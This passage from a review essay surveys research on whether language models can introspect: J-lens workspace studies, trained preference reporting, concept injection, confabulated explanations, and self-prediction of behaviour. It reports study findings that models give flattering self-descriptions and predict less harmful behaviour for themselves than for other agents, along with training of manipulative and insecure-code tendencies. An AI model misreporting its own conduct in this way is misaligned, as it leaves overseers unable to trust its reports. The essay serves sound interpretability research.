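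In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache also objected that nobody had shown ignition in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, it settled close to the activation for one country or the other. The theory predicts this kind of threshold, but Dehaene and Naccache still don't think ignition has been fully demonstrated.

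Another group of invited experts, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, were more cautious. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separates three claims. The weakest is that some representations in the model are accessible for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a full global workspace, which also requires specialised modules that all receive the same information.

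Butlin and colleagues accept the weakest claim but are not yet convinced of the second. They point out that J-lens vectors may have wide effects because the lens selects vectors with large effects, even if each vector works through a separate mechanism. The best evidence against this is a small group of components that copy J-space content from one token to later tokens more faithfully than they copy other content. They find this evidence inconclusive because average scores could hide components that each copy only a fragment of the J-space.

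The character count example doesn't depend on whether accessible representations form one workspace or many separate channels, because in either case the count is not among them while the model wraps lines. The commentators also agree that the results leave open whether the model has experiences, except for Dehaene and Naccache, who doubt that this is a separate question.

### Replications and later work

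Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, repeated some of the experiments with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from Alibaba. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda says he is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure of the detailed claims about its structure.

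Nanda's replication had mixed results. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect on the readout. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.

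The result for two-step questions was ambiguous. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the experiment gave little evidence that Qwen was using the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He does not list the line-wrapping or Spanish-to-French experiments among those he repeated, so the evidence for them still comes from Anthropic's models, with 11 passages for line-wrapping and 8 for Spanish-to-French.

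The J-lens did worse in an informal test on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The older logit lens was better at predicting the model's next token at all 11 layers of one version and 22 of 23 layers of a larger one. This result is not very damaging, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token, and they attribute this to its purpose. The J-lens also did worse on the five tokens after that, which is more of a problem because it is supposed to capture what a model may say later. But the test did not examine unstated intermediate concepts, where the J-lens had its advantage on Claude.

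Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) have since worked on the theory behind the lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, they describe the readout as an expectation about the model's future outputs, made up of near-term predictions and a few broader concepts. They report that separating the two kinds of content makes the lens better at finding the right intermediate concept.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that on several open models the lens is better than other linear methods at picking out slow features (those whose influence persists over many tokens) that affect the output. This may be another reason the lens shows no count during line-wrapping. A running count changes with every token and matters mostly for the next line break, so it is not a slow feature, and the lens could miss it whether or not the model could report it.

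The lens is also limited because it has vectors only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", the name for an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words, and a breed of dog may not show up at all. Numbers are a particular concern because, as Nanda points out, many models split a number such as 22 into separate digits, although they probably have a single representation for twenty-two.

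When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in a range of questions, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and number words were among the least successful. The researchers could not tell whether Claude was calculating outside the J-space or representing small numbers in a way that the vectors for number words do not match. The same doubt applies to the line-wrapping result, though less strongly, because the lens did detect the count when the model had to report it. Gurnee and colleagues and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* have both explored lenses for longer phrases, which would allow a stricter test. If those lenses also failed to detect the count while the model wrapped lines, the original lens's limited vocabulary would be a less likely explanation.

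## A model that learned preferences before it could report them

While Claude wraps lines, the character count stays out of the J-space, but Claude can state it as soon as someone asks. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model that for a time was more like the patient DF, because it made choices using preferences it could not accurately state. With more training on the choices alone, its statements became accurate. The researchers had set the preferences, so they knew what the model was supposed to learn and could look for what had changed inside it.

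### Choosing for a hundred characters

The main model was Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 64 layers. It learned to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. For example, Prometheus chooses hotels and Gregor Samsa chooses washing machines. The options differ in five attributes, and each character has a hidden preference weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A program drew these weights at random, so a character may well prefer noisy hotels.

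To score an option, the program expresses each attribute as a fraction of its possible range, multiplies it by the preference weight and adds up the results. The model receives two options and learns to answer with the letter of the one that scores higher. No training example contains the preference weights or a request to state them.

In one decision, Prometheus can stay in a new hotel 2.8 miles from the city centre, with 458-square-foot rooms, 4.0 stars and 37 decibels of noise. The other hotel is two years old and 4.9 miles out, with 428-square-foot rooms, 3.1 stars and 46 decibels. Most people would choose the first. But suppose that Prometheus has the hidden weights in the table below, which are invented for illustration. Suppose also that, as fractions of the possible ranges, the first hotel is 0.21 lower in distance, 0.06 higher in room size, 0.30 higher in rating, 0.20 lower in noise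 and 0.04 lower in age. Its score minus the second hotel's is then

100(−0.21) − 40(0.06) − 60(0.30) + 30(−0.20) + 20(−0.04) = −48.2

so the correct answer is the second hotel.

To find out which preferences the model has actually learned, the researchers give it 16 decisions per character and fit a logistic regression. This looks for the five numbers *b* that best predict the model's choices from the differences *d* between the options:

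P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₁*d*₁ + … + *b*₅*d*₅))

The regression uses the probability that the model gives to each answer, because a 98% preference is more informative than a 52% one. The researchers rescale the resulting weights so that the largest in size is 100 or −100. They also ask the model 24 times how heavily it weighs each attribute, and average the answers. They ask in separate conversations, so the model cannot see its earlier choices and work out its preferences from them.

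Here are invented results for two versions of the model that choose identically but report differently:

| Attribute | Hidden weight | Recovered from choices | Stated by version 1 | Stated by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | 100 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Room size | −40 | −10 | 60 | −50 |
| Guest rating | −60 | −70 | −10 | −50 |
| Noise | 30 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Age | 20 | −20 | −50 | 20 |

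The recovered weights correlate with the hidden ones at 0.91, so the model has largely learned Prometheus's preferences. The stated weights correlate with the recovered ones at 0.26 for version 1 and 0.81 for version 2. This second comparison measures what Atkinson and colleagues call faithfulness, which is how well the model's reports match what it does, even where it has learned the wrong preference.

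### Accurate choices, then accurate reports

In a copy of the model saved early in training (checkpoint 1000), the model's choices had an average correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had still not trained on any reports.

Before training, every Qwen3 model except the smallest gave reports that matched its choices better than chance, probably because common sense about hotels and washing machines shaped both. This match disappeared when the models learned random preferences, but the 32B model's reports later began to track its new preferences.

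The model at checkpoint 1000 is a good example of limited accessibility because its choices show what information it used. It is also relevant to Shanks and St. John's objection about knowledge stored in something like network weights. The model's preferences are stored that way, yet the later checkpoint could report them, so storing information in weights does not by itself prevent a model from reporting it.

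However, these figures come from the model answering immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let it reason in writing first, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training. They tested this on only one training run, but the result suggests that the early model could report more than its immediate answers showed. Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion requires a reasonable effort to draw the information out, so by that standard the gap at checkpoint 1000 is smaller than 0.25 implies.

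### Why the location of the preferences might matter

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference appears in early enough layers. Qwen presumably already had some machinery for putting preferences into words before this training. Information passes through the layers in order, so a preference that enters the calculation after that machinery comes too late to be reported, though it can still change whether the model chooses A or B.

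Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, had described a similar constraint on answering factual questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model first has to identify John Lennon in its early layers and then find his spouse in later ones. The second step may start so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs.

This may also be why written reasoning helps. The text a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

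The researchers could test the idea because they had put all the new learning into an adapter, a small set of extra numbers attached to each layer, and left the original network unchanged. They removed the adapter from every layer either before or after a certain point, and moved that point through the network. In the later checkpoint, both the choices and the reports responded to the removal five to six layers earlier than in the earlier checkpoint. So the preferences had moved towards the front of the network as the reports improved. Atkinson and colleagues do not know why the preferences moved, and other things could also have changed between the two checkpoints.

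Stronger evidence comes from limiting which layers can learn the preferences. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, chose well but reported badly when the adapter covered every layer. Atkinson and colleagues retrained it with the adapter on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. With 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more faithful than when later layers could also learn, and its choices still matched the hidden weights at 0.75 or better.

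A smaller adapter might have improved the reports simply by being smaller. To rule this out, the researchers trained only the later layers. Faithfulness was about zero when they trained the last 20 layers or fewer, and negative when they trained the last 25, 30 or 35. The fairest comparison is between the first 20 layers and the last 20, since each is half the network. Of these two, only training the first 20 gave good reports.

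Research on other kinds of training also suggests that the location of a change within a model matters. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the choice of layers to train affects how far a model's new traits spread beyond the training examples. It also cites a 2025 finding that traits transfer more strongly when an early layer changes.

### Shared causes as a test of a report

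A report can be accurate without being introspective, because introspection also requires that the reported state cause the report. To test for introspection, researchers usually train a preference into a model and check whether its report changes to match. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) explains that the training might change the preference and the report separately, making the report accurate even though it doesn't depend on the preference. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who correctly says that they rely on a certain mental shortcut, but only because they have read that people generally do.

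A small change to a network can make it describe a new tendency. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to take risks, write insecure code or manipulate someone into saying a particular word. Training the simplest possible kind of adapter on one layer was enough for the models to describe these tendencies in many of their answers. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations worked about as well. This doesn't show whether the descriptions depended on the tendencies, because those numbers might produce risky choices and the word "risk" through separate mechanisms.

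Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked at whether the same parts of the network drive the choice and the report. They froze the two checkpoints of the 32B model, added a second, lightweight adapter to each, and trained both new adapters on the same data about one new character. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the model built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the one built on the late checkpoint.

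They then turned each lightweight adapter up from off to fully on and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the change in the model's output. This gave one list of contributions for choosing and another for reporting. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. If four components contribute 3, 2, 0 and 0 to a choice and 2, 3, 0 and 0 to a report, the similarity is 12/13, or about 0.92. If the report depends only on the other two components, the similarity is 0.

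The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but they peaked at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones, which fits the idea that these models' preferences came too late to be reported.

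These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence that choices and reports shared more causes in the faithful models. It is weaker evidence that the similarity score detects faithfulness, because all the faithful models were built on one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on another. Any other difference between the checkpoints could have affected all 32 comparisons. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing 100 characters within checkpoint 1000. The correlation between similarity and faithfulness in that analysis was only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

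The scores also overlap too much to judge a single model by its score. The faithful models averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so many scored no higher than unfaithful models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but do not come from what drives its choices.

They regard a high score as sufficient evidence of faithfulness, but this seems too strong. A model that always reversed its preferences when reporting them could score high by using the same components for both tasks, even though every report would be wrong. The method is appealing because nobody has to understand a report to apply it, but for the same reason it can't detect a reversal.

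### Smaller models and another family

A model can report the opposite of the preferences its choices show. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and all of them eventually chose well, with correlations of about 0.9. Only the largest began to recover faithful reports. The 4B and 8B models ended up with clearly negative faithfulness, so they tended to report liking what they avoided choosing.

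Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. The 14B model also had negative scores when its later layers could learn, so they speculate that it held both an early, faithful version of the preferences and a late, unfaithful one. The smaller models may have had only the late version. That would explain why their reports were unfaithful, but not why the reports reversed the choices rather than being unrelated to them.

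The researchers repeated the training on two of Google's Gemma-4 models, E4B and 31B, with 15 combinations of settings. Only some runs of the larger model produced both good choices and faithful reports. Choices and reports improved together in those runs, and in the other runs with good choices the reports never became faithful. The delay in Qwen3-32B is therefore not a stage that all models go through. The researchers had also picked the Qwen training set-up from 15 candidates partly for the faithfulness of its reports. But a faithful Gemma model did store its preferences in early layers, so the Gemma results support the explanation based on where preferences are stored better than they support the delay.

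### Training a model to report better

The task comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025). Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each of 100 characters. After training, the models' choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, and their reports correlated with their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, correlated with the trained models' choices at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result.

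Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports, which Atkinson and colleagues had deliberately avoided. They trained the models on half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models had not seen correct reports for the characters in the test, so they must have learned something more general than a set of answers.

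The training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their existing preferences. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The training therefore carried over, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can describe an ordinary preference from general information about what hotel guests usually like, without using whatever drives its own choices.

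People do about as well on a similar task. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then said how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between their reports and their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. To test whether participants had worked out their preferences by remembering their choices, the researchers showed all of a person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to describe that person's preferences accurately. The observers did worse, which suggests that the participants knew something that their choices did not reveal.

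### What an artificial task can establish

The experiments show that a network can use a preference well but report it badly, and that in at least one model, where the preference is stored affects whether the model can report it. It is less clear what kind of self-knowledge the accurate reports involve. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But they note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the training might have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model looks up without monitoring any decision.

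The evidence of shared components makes it less likely that faithful models store such a fact entirely separately from the preference, but it doesn't show that they observe themselves deciding. The model gives its report in a separate conversation and never outputs a decision there, so the report describes a lasting tendency, not the process behind a particular choice. The prompts also ask the model to imagine being Prometheus. It may have learned what Prometheus likes as someone learns a friend's taste, in which case its reports would not be introspection.

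Real decisions are also harder to check, because nobody has set the preferences in advance. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose patients or defer the decision, and to rate how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would be. The ratings that GPT-5 gave at its lowest reasoning setting predicted only 24% of its decisions, while ratings inferred from the decisions predicted 82%. For Llama 4, the figures were 55% and 61%. The inferred ratings had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the models' decisions. But a model that stated its real priorities should have come close to them, and only Llama did.

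## What language models say about their own processing

When people explain a choice, they often give the explanation someone else would have guessed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded from this and other evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They proposed that people look for a plausible cause, using general beliefs about what influences such choices. On this view, an explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

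In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Some of these denials may have been correct, since some people would have picked the same pair wherever it lay, but they cannot all have been correct.

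Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat, and it stayed steady while they looked at pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds meant nothing, but they did not say they were less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson asked for the correlation between reports and behaviour in such studies. Only three researchers could still provide it, and all three figures were close to zero.

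To find out where people's explanations come from, the experimenters compared participants with observers, who knew only a description of the situation and guessed what would influence someone in it. The two groups gave similar answers. The main criticism of this comparison is in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), where Adair and Spinner argue that similar answers don't show whether participants remembered the real process, because an observer with good general knowledge may give the same answer as a participant who does remember. They also argue that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. A better test would check both groups' answers against the real influences to see whether participants are more accurate. Participants were more accurate than observers in the study of homes and films by Morris, Carlson and colleagues.

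*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment asked people about the causes of their decision, not the decision process itself. A shopper may correctly remember feeling the fabric and liking the last pair best, without knowing that its position made her like it. The objection fairly limits what the experiment shows about introspection, but shoppers who denied that position mattered were still claiming something they had no way of observing.

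### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

To see what the model had done, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It consists of features, units that each respond to something fairly recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then drew the strongest links as a graph. They checked such graphs by suppressing or activating features in the original model and seeing whether its later activity changed as predicted.

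The graph for this sum had two main paths. One combined the approximate sizes of the numbers to give an estimate of roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the right answer.

The model learned to add in a different way from how it learned to explain addition. Training rewards accurate predictions of text, so any internal method that gives correct sums will do. The model learned to explain sums by predicting text in which people explain them, usually by describing carrying. Nothing in this training rewards an explanation for matching the model's own calculation. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because someone who had never seen inside the model would have guessed the same explanation.

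This is a clear case of confabulation, although the graph describes the substitute and omits some of the original calculation. The case is also narrow, because if the model had written out its working before answering, the carried 1 would have been in the text for it to use, and the same explanation might have been true.

### Injecting a concept

A model that gives one false explanation may still give other reports that depend on its internal states. This is easier to test if the researcher knows what state the model is in, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created the state using a method called concept injection.

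Lindsey obtained a pattern for "bread", for example, by recording the model's activation after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added a multiple of the bread pattern to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

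A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before it named the concept, and then named the right one. This order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could work out from its own words that something was wrong. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the most effective strength, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey ran these tests in 2025, so the figure may not hold for later models.

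Without an injection, the models released to the public did not claim to detect a thought in any of 100 trials. A model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, but this is far below 20%. The online version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes other controls:

- Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers.
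- Random patterns led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength.
- An injection might make the model want to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an excuse. When the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still reported detection in 18% of 50 trials.

The result depends heavily on telling the model what might happen. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

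Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspection only if the report is accurate, the state caused it through processes inside the model rather than through words the model had already written, and the model represented the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose a researcher injects a pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to say "love", then asks the model what it is thinking about. It may answer "love" only because the injection made that word more likely. Asking whether it notices anything unexpected is a better test, because the injection promotes "love" rather than "yes". A "yes" is still only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, and Lindsey says the experiments do not demonstrate such a representation.

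In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that answer, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. Whether the model calls the word intentional therefore seems to depend partly on what its earlier activations had prepared it to say, but the reason it gives is confabulated.

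### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

A model's report that it detects a thought about bread contains two claims, that a thought is present and that the thought is about bread. These claims may have different sources. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) separated them in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* by repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public.

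| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injected thought, depending on the layer | 4–54% | 4–32% |
| Reports one and names the right concept | 1–14% | 1–13% |
| Reports one when there was no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 75% | 21% |

The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If the models could partly read the concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it. Wrong guesses also came earlier than correct ones. In Qwen, they appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct names appeared after an average of about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think the models then guess, and are sometimes right because the injection still makes the concept's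 name more likely. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people use a plausible story to fill in what introspection cannot supply.

To test whether the results depended on continuing the injection, the researchers stopped it before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed. At later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often, but at earlier layers the difference was not significant. The earlier layers include those where the researchers trust the detection results most, so some information about the concept may have remained there in a form the model could use.

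The researchers had to choose layers carefully because injection can also make a model answer yes to similar questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree does not explain the whole result.

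A model's "no" is not reliable either. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, before later layers reversed this. Singh and colleagues describe related work by Macar and others, in which adding a single learned pattern to Google's Gemma-3-27B increased its reports of detection by about 75% while leaving the underlying calculation largely intact. Like the patient GY's denials, a model's "no" may therefore reflect a strict criterion for saying "yes".

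The study shows that when these two models correctly name an injected thought, this does not prove that they read its content. They may still be able to detect that a thought was injected. The study did not test Claude.

### Is the model noticing its own activations?

Lindsey's control with unrelated questions counted how often the model answered "yes", which can hide a large change in the model's preference between "yes" and "no". The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* instead measures the shift in that preference on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means both answers are equally likely and negative numbers mean "no" is more likely. A shift from −8 to −5 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.7%, so the model still almost always answers "no". A shift of the same size from −1 to 2 raises the probability from 27% to 88%. An injection could therefore shift the preference equally on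 two questions but change the model's usual answer to only one.

In 14 open models, injection shifted answers towards "yes" by about the same amount on average for the question about injected thoughts as for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", though individual models differed widely in both directions. The post attributes the shift to injection making models less certain of any answer, which pushes a confident "no" towards "yes". Some of the post's own results do not fit this explanation, and Lederman and Mahowald found that injection pushed their models further towards "no" on ordinary questions whose correct answer is "no".

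In the post's other test, which is harder to dismiss, models had to say whether they detected a thought about oceans after an injection of either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". A model that could recognise the thought's content should have said "yes" more readily when the injected concept matched the question. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detection does not depend on content.

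Singh and colleagues asked whether detection concerns the model's internal states. In an added condition, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the models could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma-3-27B often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When prompt manipulation was a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported any intervention in either version.

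The researchers conclude that the models may only be detecting something irregular, whether in the text or in the activations that were changed. That is a reasonable alternative to introspection, but the failure with three options is ambiguous. The sentences about being obsessed were in the prompt, so a model could have identified that condition by reading. A model that fails to do so may not have understood the task, and the results also varied with the wording of the instructions. Lindsey's models did better on a related test. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while they were reading a sentence, and they could often both copy the sentence and name the concept, although that sentence was not meant to make them think about anything.

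In another line of research, a model sees example sentences, each with a label calculated from its own activations, and must predict the label for a new sentence. Singh and colleagues found that a simple probe could predict such labels about as well from the network's input alone, before any layer had processed it. In one version, the labels largely followed whether a sentence described something unethical, so a model could succeed by judging the sentence. When the researchers instead based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, performance fell close to the level of always guessing the most common label. The original results are therefore not evidence that models monitor their activations, because the task did not require them to.

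Singh and colleagues argue that passing every such test would not show that a model introspects in the strong sense. A network that judges whether a review is positive uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody calls that introspection. They argue that strong introspection needs a separate process that takes the model's own processing as its subject, and that only evidence from inside the network could show that such a process exists. Atkinson and colleagues took a step toward such evidence by comparing the components behind a choice with those behind a report.

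### Descriptions that would fit any model

People who want to know how a model will behave are more likely to ask it about its habits, such as whether it would lie under pressure, than about its activations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such answers describe the particular model that gives them. They measured behaviour in nine sets of tests, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Within each set, they compared rates across situations, such as questions on different school subjects, and asked models to predict those rates.

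The study's 12 entries came from six companies and included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning. The table shows the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the model's measured behaviour.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model describes AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
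| Model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model describes AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models say about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models answered more accurately when they saw the exact questions, but not when they were asked about themselves. The 0.35 figure exaggerates the advantage of asking other models, because averaging several answers removes some random error. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they were hardly more accurate about the model that gave them.

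This repeats Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants with observers, and improves on it by also measuring how the models actually behaved. The comparison is less informative in tests where models behave alike. Nearly all models have difficulty with the same subjects, so a model's self-description could be perfectly accurate and still fit the others. But the models differed greatly in how they followed policies as customer-service agents, and their self-descriptions were not much better there. After controlling for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated weakly (0.12) with a model's own behaviour. Some of that correlation may come from self-knowledge, or it may only reflect a better reading of the questions.

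The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models were not significantly better at describing themselves, but the results are uncertain enough that they could be modestly better.

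Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved for the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

These results mean that a model's statement "I would not do that" is not good evidence of how it will behave, but they do not show that a model cannot report a state it is in. Blandfort and Pawar point out that how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations is not represented in any one set of activations, so the model may have no such information to draw on when someone asks. An injected concept, however, is present in the activations while the model is being asked about it.

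### Ratings that follow the question

Psychologists often ask people to rate their mood on a numerical scale. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tried this with small language models during ordinary conversations about topics such as meal planning. After each turn, the model rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. Probes trained on contrasting responses, such as happy and sad ones, separately measured each state from the model's activations.

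A model that always gives its most likely number tends to repeat the same one. Martorell therefore averaged all ten digits, weighting each by its probability. If a model gives a 60% probability to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5, its rating is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1. The average can reveal small changes that would not alter the chosen digit.

The first version of the study reported that ratings followed the probes well. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ratings and the probe's measure of the state before the question was between 0.40 and 0.76. The current version covers more models and reports a much weaker relationship. Among the combinations of model and state where ratings and probe measurements had a significant positive relationship, the state before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the state after the question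 explained 13.6%.

Asking the question changed the state the probe measured, so the rating mostly reflected a state the question had helped produce. Even the 13.6% may be too high, because a probe applied just before the model answers could be detecting the number it is about to give.

The ratings were also not specific to the state in question. A model's rating of one state was often more closely related to the probe for a different state than to the probe for that state. Ratings of the four states tended to rise and fall together, although the probes' measurements from before the question did not. A model's ratings of itself also resembled its ratings of the user. Larger models, up to 27 billion weights, distinguished somewhat better between themselves and the user in their ratings, but those ratings did not follow the intended state more closely.

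Adding a probe's pattern to the activations changed the ratings in the expected direction, so the ratings depend partly on internal states. An accurate rating is therefore introspective by the simplest definition. But at least in models of this size, these results rule out using such ratings to find out what state a model was in before anyone asked. The earlier activations are still available to the model when it answers, but Martorell found no strong evidence that it uses them.

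## Reading a network's states without asking it

Martorell's study showed that asking a model to rate its own state can change that state. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's activations directly.

### Training and checking a probe

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To recover a category, such as a word's part of speech, the probe uses a separate list of weights to compute a score for each label. It then converts the scores into probabilities, each proportional to *e* raised to that label's score.

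For example, if an activation is (2, −1) and the probe's weights are (1, 0.5) for "noun" and (−0.5, 1) for "verb", the scores are 1.5 and −2, and the probe gives "noun" a probability of about 97%. Training the probe adjusts its weights in small steps to make the correct labels more probable, and leaves the model unchanged.

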